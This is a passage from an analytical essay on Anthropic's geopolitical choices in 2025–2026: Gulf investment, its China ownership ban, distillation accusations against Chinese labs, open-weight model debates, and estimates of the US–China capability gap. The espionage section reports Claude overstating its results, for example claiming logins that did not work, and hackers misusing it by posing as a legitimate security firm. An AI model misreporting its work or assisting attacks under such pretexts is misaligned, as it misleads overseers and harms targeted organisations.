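Anthropic (2026) listed both Gulf funds in its announcement of the February round. The announcement of the May round carried by GIC listed MGX, but not QIA, among the significant investors. Darasha reported in *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* that QIA had taken part and increased its investment. The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026) also counted the Abu Dhabi Investment Council among Anthropic's major backers, without tying it to a particular round.

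It is harder to establish how much the Gulf funds paid. bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025) noted that QIA's stake in the first round was undisclosed. An MGX spokesperson said the fund had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion when Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading.

That figure allows a rough estimate of how much MGX invested. At the closing price Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion, so MGX must have owned more than 1 percent of it. If MGX had bought all its shares at the February valuation, it would have needed to invest about $5.5 billion to make that gain. At the May valuation it would have needed about $24 billion. Counting the new shares that Anthropic issued in between would raise both figures somewhat. But *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX already had a stake before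 February, and cheaper early shares would lower the total. MGX therefore probably invested several billion dollars, not tens of billions.

GIC, for comparison, co-led the February round and had put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic over three rounds, Chong reported in *‘IPO and beyond’: GIC to stay invested in Anthropic following Nasdaq debut*. The three private rounds after Amodei's message raised $108 billion, including $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised. Even if MGX and QIA together supplied $15 billion, which may be an overestimate, their share would be only about 14 percent.

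Anthropic might have managed without Gulf investment. By June 30, 2026, it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the stock market prospectus quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it had used only $9.4 billion.

Amodei could not have known this in July 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $5 billion that August to $14 billion by February 2026, and other investors valued the company five times as highly in May 2026 as in September 2025. Anthropic's need for capital was also greater than its cash balance suggests. It had promised to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, more than three times the cash it held, and suppliers are more likely to sign such contracts with a company that has large reserves. Amodei's claim that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder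 without Gulf money was reasonable when he made it, but it looks weaker now.

### Whether a stake can be purely financial

There is a good case for treating Gulf investment differently from putting hardware in the Gulf. The Gulf states have plenty of capital, and QIA alone manages more than $580 billion. They lack advanced chips, which they can get only with American permission. A profit on Anthropic's shares adds a little to their wealth, whereas a large training cluster would give them computing power they could not easily get otherwise. A government can also seize a data centre on its own territory or try to steal the models stored there, neither of which a minority shareholder can do.

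Formal control is not much of a worry either. Under the share structure in the prospectus, the founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, so a fund with 1 or 2 percent of the company could not outvote them. QIA's motives, at least, seem to have been commercial. Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025) cites a person familiar with QIA's first investment, who said the fund saw Anthropic as a leader in AI for businesses and in generating code.

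Amodei himself worried about informal influence. He wrote that the implicit promise of investing in future rounds could give the Gulf funds "some soft power" and make it a bit harder to resist their other requests later. He also feared that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to some of those requests. According to WIRED, he planned to see how much the company could raise without such concessions, which he guessed was still many billions, and to hold firm if the investors asked for more.

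This is a weak safeguard, because it depends on the company's willingness to refuse money it has just said it needs. An investor's hopes for a future deal matter more to a company that regularly seeks new funding. Anthropic raised money four times in fourteen months, so almost every request from a Gulf fund would have come shortly before another round. It also matters who the investor is. MGX's chairman, Semafor noted, is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. He plausibly wants more from American AI companies than a return on shares, since his country is trying to become a major site for AI data centres.

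There is little sign so far that Anthropic gave way. Its announcements of the September and February rounds mention no data centre in the Gulf and no board seat for a Gulf fund. In January 2026, weeks before MGX co-led the February round, Amodei publicly listed non-democratic countries with large data centres among the dangers of powerful AI, though he ranked them below the CCP. This is decent evidence that the hope of Gulf money had not silenced him, but it is not conclusive. Soft power works mainly by leading a company to soften its criticism or quietly grant requests, and outsiders would rarely see either.

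The danger has probably shrunk since 2025. A company with more than $130 billion in hand can turn down an investor, and in November 2026 demand was strong enough for Anthropic to enlarge its share offering and price it above the initial range. MGX also co-led a $122 billion round for OpenAI and joined a $20 billion round for xAI, so it profits from several competing labs and depends less on any one of them. But this means that MGX's money at best helped Anthropic keep up with those rivals.

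### The charge of hypocrisy

Critics focused on the contrast with Anthropic's public image. Tangermann, of the technology site Futurism, thought the company was abandoning its ethics in the rush for funding. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted the message with a sentence from "Machines of Loving Grace", in which Amodei had written that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

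The contrast has limits, because a passive shareholder does not set those terms and Amodei had never proposed cutting other countries off from the benefits of AI. In the entente strategy, however, he had offered them a share of those benefits in return for supporting the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. The Gulf governments would receive a share of Anthropic's profits without any political condition.

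Amodei expected the criticism, predicting a "comms headache" and complaining that the media were always looking for hypocrisy while being "very stupid" about matters of substance. According to WIRED, he also argued that a company can, without contradicting itself, say that nobody should be allowed to do something and then reluctantly do it once that policy has failed and everyone else is doing it.

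The reply is sound in many cases. A person who wants higher taxes is not a hypocrite for paying only what the law requires, because one person's extra payment achieves almost nothing. Similarly, if Anthropic had refused the Gulf funds' money, the funds could have invested it in OpenAI or xAI, and the "dictators" would have been about as rich. But this assumes that the only objection to the investment is its effect on the world. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to do business with such governments will not be persuaded because competitors do it.

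The reply also justifies too much. The rule Anthropic had lobbied for that spring covered chips and data centres, not who could buy shares in AI companies. If the failure of a common rule freed the company from following it, Anthropic could also have put data centres in the Gulf, as its competitors were doing. Amodei refused to go that far, arguing separately that AI hardware is dangerous in the hands of authoritarian governments. His position on chips for China rests on the same argument, which is a better defence of Anthropic than pointing to what its competitors do.

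## 2025–2026: Chinese companies as barred customers, accused copiers and competitors

Anthropic was stricter with Chinese companies than with Gulf governments. In January 2025 Amodei said he regarded the government DeepSeek answered to as an adversary, but not DeepSeek itself. From September 2025 Anthropic distinguished less between the two. It stopped serving Chinese-owned companies and accused four Chinese developers of copying Claude. It later found itself competing with one of them, Moonshot AI, for American customers.

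### The September 2025 ownership rule

Anthropic's terms already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies could still sign up through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of a barred region, wherever they operate (Anthropic, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). These include any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region.

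A Singaporean company 60 percent owned by a Beijing company would therefore lose access. A company with a 40 percent Chinese shareholder would not automatically lose it, but the wording allowed Anthropic to refuse service if that shareholder was in control. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, listed ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect. An observer quoted by the Daily Tribune (2025) called the rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company.

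Anthropic explained that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees prefer. Amodei had said much the same about DeepSeek's researchers in January, but now Anthropic treated it as a reason to refuse a company's business. It also feared that Chinese-owned subsidiaries might use Claude to build products for the military, to improve their own models through distillation, or to "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from America and its allies.

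The last reason is commercial as well as strategic, because Anthropic is one of those trusted companies. Amodei's earlier arguments were about the danger of China's government gaining military dominance. Here Anthropic also counted the prospect of a Chinese company winning customers as a harm.

China was the only country Anthropic named when it announced the rule, as an example of "adversarial nations". The rule did not apply to authoritarian countries in general. That same month, Anthropic announced the Qatari state fund as a significant investor, and it kept selling in the Gulf.

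An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company the low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. If that meant $200 million to $300 million, it was about 4 to 6 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the time. Outsiders cannot check the figure, but giving up that much is some evidence that the company believed its security argument. The evidence is not conclusive, because a company may also give up a customer it expects to become a competitor.

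At least one researcher also left Anthropic partly because of the announcement. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese-born physicist who had worked there for less than a year, moved to Google DeepMind that September. He wrote on his blog that Anthropic's anti-China statements accounted for about 40 percent of his decision, and he objected most to the company calling China an adversarial nation. He thought most of his former colleagues would disagree with the phrase too. Calling China an adversary also makes it harder to recruit DeepSeek's engineers, which Amodei had hoped to do.

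### The November 2025 espionage report

In November 2025 Anthropic accused the Chinese state more directly, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company wrote that in mid-September it had detected hackers using Claude against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and that the hackers had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

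Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. The operators posed to Claude as a security firm running legitimate tests. Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. The company banned the accounts and informed the authorities and the organisations affected.

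Several outside security researchers were unconvinced. Investigators who expose a hacking campaign usually publish technical traces, such as the addresses of the servers involved, so others can check the attribution and search their own networks. Anthropic published none and did not explain how it linked the group to the Chinese state. Some researchers also doubted the 80 to 90 percent figure, or thought it unremarkable because hackers have long automated much of their work with ordinary tools.

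Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The accusation doesn't fit this case well, because the hackers had used Claude, a closed model. Anthropic could see what the accounts were doing and had little reason to invent an embarrassing misuse of its own product. This makes it credible that someone used Claude to attack these organisations, but readers have to take the connection to the Chinese government on trust.

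The ownership rule could not have stopped these hackers, because it only works against customers who reveal who they are. Anthropic had the same problem with the companies it accused the following year.

### The distillation accusations

In January 2025, Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models. On February 23, 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

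Distillation can involve more than training on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and the grades could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. It also allegedly asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would help train a reasoning model. Some prompts asked for harmless versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought these were probably meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

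Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot, but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three companies. DeepSeek reported fine-tuning R1 on about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 exchanges could help train a model but could not account for most of what it can do.

The labs reached Claude through services that resell access to American models. These services spread requests over many accounts, replaced any account that Anthropic banned, and mixed the labs' prompts with those of ordinary customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of a prompt that looks harmless on its own, such as one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

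Anthropic used internet addresses, payment methods and data attached to the requests to identify the labs. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

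Anthropic gave more detail here than it did for the espionage campaign, but again did not publish the underlying records. Just Security noted that OpenAI had described a similar pattern to a House committee, including code that DeepSeek employees wrote to get access to American models. OpenAI also competes with the Chinese labs, so it is not neutral, but its account offers some independent support because it could observe its own traffic.

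Anthropic made a second round of accusations in a letter dated June 10, which Reuters saw. The company accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab of the largest known campaign against it. The operators had allegedly generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day. Alibaba did not immediately comment. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic asked Washington for tighter chip controls and for laws penalising developers that run such operations. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out that existing export controls did not cover distillation.

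### Distillation and the case for chip controls

With these accusations, Anthropic changed its explanation of Chinese progress. In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei had explained V3's low cost without attributing it to distillation. A year later Anthropic wrote that the Chinese labs' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It gave no measurement of how much the extraction had improved any of the Chinese models.

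Anthropic argued that the distillation attacks strengthened the case for export controls. Withholding chips would achieve little if Chinese companies could match American models through ingenuity alone, but Anthropic said people thought the controls were ineffective only because they could not see the distillation. It added that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips.

That conclusion is only partly right, because training on millions of answers takes chips, but far fewer than developing the same abilities from scratch. Amodei conceded this in July 2026, when he wrote that distillation lets China build much better models than its chips would otherwise allow, and "thus partially evade chip bans". Each successful campaign therefore weakens the controls, so Anthropic has to stop the copying as well as the supply of chips.

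The Trump administration, which had rejected most of Anthropic's advice on chips, was more receptive to its complaints about distillation. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that White House adviser Michael Kratsios thought distilled models' abilities might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting distillation.

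The National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency then issued a joint advisory on September 8. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies named the four companies Anthropic had accused, along with StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they build models. The agencies dated DeepSeek's campaigns from late 2024 and said its well-known training cost of $5.6 million left out the data it had obtained through distillation. If that date is right, the campaigns began before Amodei wrote his essay.

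The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that Beijing ordered or paid for them. Amodei had gone further in July, when he described the operations as "backed by an authoritarian state". His claim may be true, but the advisory does not establish it. Anthropic's argument for treating distillation as a threat to national security, rather than as a commercial problem, is much stronger if the state is behind it.

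### The Chinese denial and the charge of a double standard

China's government first responded directly on July 27, 2026, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said the accusations had no evidence behind them and were a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models had appeared too soon after the leading American ones for copying to explain them, and that some were already among the best in the world.

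China's commerce ministry replied again the day after the American advisory. In the translation in the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, it called distillation "a neutral technical method" and accused America's security agencies of serving the interests of individual companies. It also complained that some American AI companies put "broad geographical restrictions" in their user agreements. It did not name the companies, but the description fits Anthropic's ownership rule.

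These replies are in tension, because the ministry would not need to argue that distillation is normal if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. The ministry never addressed the fraudulent accounts, the most specific part of Anthropic's accusation.

Some Western commentators also thought Anthropic had made too much of distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs* explained that the term originally meant a 2015 technique for matching a larger model's probabilities, and that what labs do today is better described as training on synthetic data. Fortune (2026) asked where the line falls between theft and standard practice. Anthropic itself calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and says frontier labs routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

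American companies do learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American lab, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital, an American investment firm. But Moonshot had released K2.5 openly, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their models' outputs, and the Chinese labs allegedly used false accounts to get access that Anthropic had refused them. These differences are a real answer to the charge of a double standard.

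Anthropic's complaint about deception and broken contracts is stronger than its appeal to ownership. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Because it built its models partly on other people's writing without asking them, it will struggle to persuade the public that training on someone else's text is theft.

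It is also uncertain how much the Chinese labs would lose if distillation stopped. The newsletter Interconnected expected a temporary setback for labs that had come to rely on the practice. It expected independent labs to suffer most, because large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data. If that is right, Anthropic's campaign would slow Moonshot and MiniMax more than the large companies that could do most for the Chinese state.

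### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The company claimed only that K3 performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) called Fable 5 the most advanced model widely available. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding, or building the parts of a website or app that users see. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 percent less.

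These results don't support the headline, because front-end coding is one skill among many and Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model. But many customers don't need the best model, and work that cost $100 on Opus 4.8 would cost about $60 on K3. Moonshot also released K3 as an open-weight model on July 27, so any company could download it, adapt it and run it on its own servers. Refusing to serve Moonshot would not stop Anthropic's own customers from switching to K3.

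On July 22 Kratsios gave an explanation that suited Anthropic. He wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Fable 5 had come out in June, so Moonshot could have used the public version for about six weeks at most. That is enough time to collect answers and fine-tune on them, especially if Moonshot moved as quickly as MiniMax allegedly had, but very little time to train the world's largest open-weight model from scratch. Distilling Fable may have improved K3, but Moonshot must have built most of the model by other means, possibly including its earlier use of Claude.

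The administration threatened sanctions. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that officials were treating small or authorised distillation as normal, but large campaigns that used fraudulent accounts or broke American companies' terms as theft. Some officials also considered restricting the use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States, which alarmed American companies that used those models or sold the chips to run them.

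### The open letter and Amodei's reply

On July 24, 77 organisations signed a letter defending open-weight models, according to PPC Land. Nvidia's Jensen Huang led the effort, and Microsoft and Meta signed. The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" and argued that openness makes AI safer, because more people can test and strengthen the models. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined.

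OpenAI's decision left Anthropic exposed to criticism. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had grouped the two companies and noted that makers of closed models stood to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Critics such as David Sacks called this regulatory capture. One critic quoted by The Next Web wrote that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy". Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, found it "far more interesting" to see who had not signed than who had. In September, Liu Shaoshan, a director at an AI institute in Shenzhen, suggested that competition from Chinese open models explained Amodei's calls for restrictions, according to ChinaTechNews (2026).

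Amodei replied in a July 27 post on Anthropic's website that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main worry was that an authoritarian government, most likely the Chinese Communist Party, would build more powerful AI than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression. He considered it irrelevant whether such a government published its models, and wrote that the most dangerous might be one it trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

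He was also worried that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open-weight models might carry a higher risk, because developers cannot monitor their use or withdraw them. But he did not think banning American businesses from using them would help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. Instead, he wanted to stop chip sales and smuggling to China, deter large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

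Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control, but rejected its claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years.

An incident earlier in July supported the signatories' case. OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026), Hugging Face said it first tried to defend itself with closed models, but their safety restrictions hindered it because they could not tell defenders from attackers. It then used a Chinese open-weight model to repel the attack. This shows that openness can help defenders in cybersecurity, where they can often repair a system in hours. It is weaker evidence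 about biology, where defenders cannot respond as fast.

### Whether Anthropic wants to suppress cheaper competitors

Amodei's reply answers the simplest form of the charge, that he cared mostly about market share. A ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models would have protected Anthropic's sales more directly than any other policy under discussion. He opposed it, while admitting that it would shield American AI companies from competition. But he risked little by opposing it, because most of the industry had already done so publicly.

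All three measures he does support would still hurt Moonshot, which would have fewer chips, less data from Claude, and a test to pass before releasing a model. The test could matter most. If developers cannot add lasting safeguards to open-weight models, a regulator who requires them will in effect ban the most capable open models, even without banning all open models. Amodei wrote that tests should settle whether the risk can be reduced, and mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on making open models safer. The effect would depend heavily on who set the standard, and Anthropic would surely try to influence it.

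His 2023 Senate testimony shows that his positions on chips and open weights predate the competition. The distillation complaint is newer, and Anthropic's commercial and security interests are hardest to separate there. Any company would object if a competitor from any country used thousands of false accounts to copy its main product.

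## January and May 2026: the Chinese Communist Party named as the main danger

By late 2025 Anthropic had named China as the country to keep behind and had stopped serving Chinese-owned companies. It had said less about why China's government worried it more than anyone else who might control powerful AI. Amodei gave his reasons in January 2026 in "The Adolescence of Technology", where he ranked those who might use AI to seize power and put the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first. *2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published on May 14, 2026, focused on the CCP and left out the rest of the ranking.

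### The ranking in "The Adolescence of Technology"

Amodei asked readers to imagine that 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. A national security adviser would want to know whether these people had dangerous aims of their own, whether terrorists could use them, and whether a government or company could use them to take power. The adviser would also worry about mass unemployment and the side effects of very fast change. Amodei ranked the CCP first only among those who might take power. He thought a seizure of power was probably a much greater danger than misuse by individuals and small groups, but he did not rank it against the danger of AI systems escaping human control.

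His main argument is that dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI could remove that limit. Armed drones could put down a revolt without soldiers. A system that read all of a country's messages could list everyone who disagreed with the government, and chatbots could use years of conversations with people to change their opinions. A "virtual Bismarck" could advise the ruler on strategy. A country with such tools might also overpower countries that lacked them.

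Amodei judged each party by its access to AI, the political power it already holds and its history of repression. China is a concern on all three. He considered it second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to take the lead. Its government is autocratic, runs a high-tech surveillance state and has used AI to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. He wrote that he felt no animus towards China, and that the Chinese people were the most likely victims.

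He ranked democracies that are competitive in AI as the second danger. He wanted to arm them because he saw no other way to resist autocracies. But the laws and customs that stop an elected government from turning its army and spies on its own citizens work partly because such an operation needs many people, and AI tools need only a few people to operate them. He added that some democracies, which he did not name, were already letting these safeguards erode.

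Non-democratic countries with large data centres came third. Such a government could seize a data centre and run the models in it, but could not build better models because it has no frontier AI company. In a footnote, he conceded that data centres in these countries might help democracies compete with the CCP, provided companies from democracies controlled them.

Amodei listed AI companies last and found it "somewhat awkward" to include them. They train the best models, know most about using them and reach tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could in principle brainwash. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal or at least look very suspicious.

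The ranking depends heavily on how much weight repression gets. If it considered only access to AI, the American government and American companies would come first. It is also odd to rank AI companies below governments that would have to seize someone else's data centre before doing any harm, since the companies already have the models and can improve them. A company has no police or army, but it could help a government that does. Amodei saw this danger and wanted the public to watch AI companies' ties to governments as well as the companies themselves.

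In his 2024 essay on the entente strategy, Amodei had not explained how AI could overcome nuclear weapons. Here he suggested that powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He wasn't sure this would work, but thought the stakes were too high to rely on nuclear deterrence. If he is right, AI could also neutralise China's nuclear weapons, so Beijing has the same reason to fear an American lead.

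He also thought countries could defend themselves with their own drones and cyberdefences only if their AI was about as powerful as the attacker's. And if each generation of AI helps to build the next, the leader might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. Even a balance of power would not satisfy him, because each government could still repress its own people.

### Limits on democratic governments

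Amodei proposed that democracies use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He applied this rule to the four tools he feared most. He considered mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at a country's own citizens entirely illegitimate. He thought autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy had proper uses in defence, but asked for extreme care and safeguards against abuse. His main fear was that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He suggested that oversight might have to include branches of government other than the executive.

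He did not think existing American law was enough. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution restricts searches, but he thought it would probably allow the government to record every conversation held in public. Nobody could have listened to so many recordings before, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He said he would support new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

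The rule is clear about surveillance and propaganda but gives little guidance on autonomous weapons. Democracies and autocracies both want them, and a democracy that fears losing to an autocracy will feel pressure to copy it. Amodei accepted that pressure when he wrote that democracies may have to match and outclass autocracies militarily. His limits therefore depend on legislators and courts resisting the executive when it can most easily claim that national survival is at stake.

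He wanted democracies to set a precedent for an international taboo through their own restraint, and thought the worst uses of AI for surveillance, propaganda and war should perhaps count as crimes against humanity. He described a possible stronger position, that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. He also wanted democracies' intelligence services to have AI they could use to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Chinese officials who read these passages would have some reason to conclude that the American lead was meant to end their rule.

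### The May paper

In the paper, Anthropic described the prospect of the CCP leading in AI as one of the greatest threats to a successful transition to transformative AI, the paper's term for what Amodei had called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic said it focused on the CCP because it saw the CCP as the regime most able to use AI to entrench authoritarian rule. The paper is advocacy by a company with a commercial interest in the outcome.

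Anthropic repeated Amodei's argument about human enforcers and added a military one. China's army was already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and Anthropic expected that a government would be able to field a new military capability within weeks. Its main example was Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released to selected partners in April. The model can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to help fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic wrote that the CCP could have used such a model against American infrastructure if a Chinese lab had built one first.

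The paper divides the competition into four fronts:

- Intelligence: which countries develop the most capable models.
- Domestic adoption: which countries make the best use of AI in business and government.
- Global distribution: whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on.
- Resilience: which countries stay politically stable as AI changes the economy.

Anthropic considered intelligence the most important factor because it expected the best models to have the largest military effects and win the most customers. But it thought China could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply abroad. It also called resilience important but did not consider it further.

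Anthropic objected to calling the competition a race because the word suggests a finish line where one side wins for good. It expected an ongoing contest. The rest of the paper fits poorly with this, because Anthropic also wrote of a race for compute, locking in a lead and a window that might soon close. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* captured the tone. If the contest has no end, a country that falls behind in 2028 can recover later. The urgency comes from the belief that AI will soon help build better AI and so make an early lead hard to reverse, which is close to having a finish line.

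### The two scenarios and the policies

In the first scenario, America and its allies have tightened their controls by 2028. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is growing. When an American lab makes a breakthrough that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies sell to only a few autocracies. America's military advantage deters aggression, and more countries join the American coalition. America also has the leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

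In the second scenario, Washington has done little or has loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The Chinese government and Chinese businesses adopt them faster than their American counterparts. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres in poorer countries, using older chips that China can spare because it has American ones for its own market. Chinese military hackers have got further into critical systems in most countries.

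Anthropic's post introducing the paper summarised the second, darker scenario as China catching up "and even overtaking America". In the scenario itself, the best Chinese models still trail by a few months in 2028, roughly as they did in May 2026, and most of the damage comes from faster adoption, cheap exports and hacking. This makes the scenario more believable than a sudden Chinese victory. It also means that a country can lead on what Anthropic calls the most important front and still do badly.

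Anthropic proposed three groups of policies:

1. Tighter controls on smuggled chips, on foreign data centres that serve Chinese labs and on chipmaking equipment, with more money for enforcement.
2. Action against distillation, including a law that makes clear it is illegal when done covertly, and help for American labs to share information about it with each other and the government.
3. Promotion of American chips and models abroad, so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese ones.

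The first group continued the lobbying of 2025. The third group would bring Anthropic customers more directly than chip controls would. Here the company supported the Trump administration's existing policy instead of opposing it.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Anthropic said the United States led by "at least several months" and acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. Outside measurements are consistent with that estimate, although they compare different things.

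The most direct estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models comes from Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch calculated how long it had been since the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was largest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release. The comparison covers models up to December 2025. By then OpenAI's o3 was eight months old, and no Chinese model had passed it.

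A second analysis by Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones from January to late May 2026. By a lenient test, the best open models were four months behind on average. Epoch recalculated the scores many times with resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5 percent of the time. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

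The gap between open and closed models is only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. Nearly all leading Chinese models have been open and the best American ones closed, but American companies also release open models, and some of Alibaba's best models are closed. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese labs were starting to keep their strongest models private. If that continues, the lag of open models will become a worse guide to where China stands.

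The average difference in score over those months was eight points. Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so eight points represent about seven months of progress. In April 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, a difference of between six and seven months at that rate.

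Two government institutes have run their own tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of benchmarks in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking and other cyber tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open models had lagged by six to ten months on these tasks.

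| Measurement | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, many benchmarks | About 8 months |
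| AISI, 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

The estimates vary partly because the methods differ. Labs release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model usually falls between two American ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 explained that a researcher can match the Chinese model to the American one above it, match it to the one below, or fit smooth lines through both countries' results and measure the distance between them. The writer preferred fitting lines because the other methods overstate or understate the gap.

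The figures for open models probably understate the American lead somewhat. Epoch AI warned that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public tests. It also noted that closed labs sometimes hold back their best models, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

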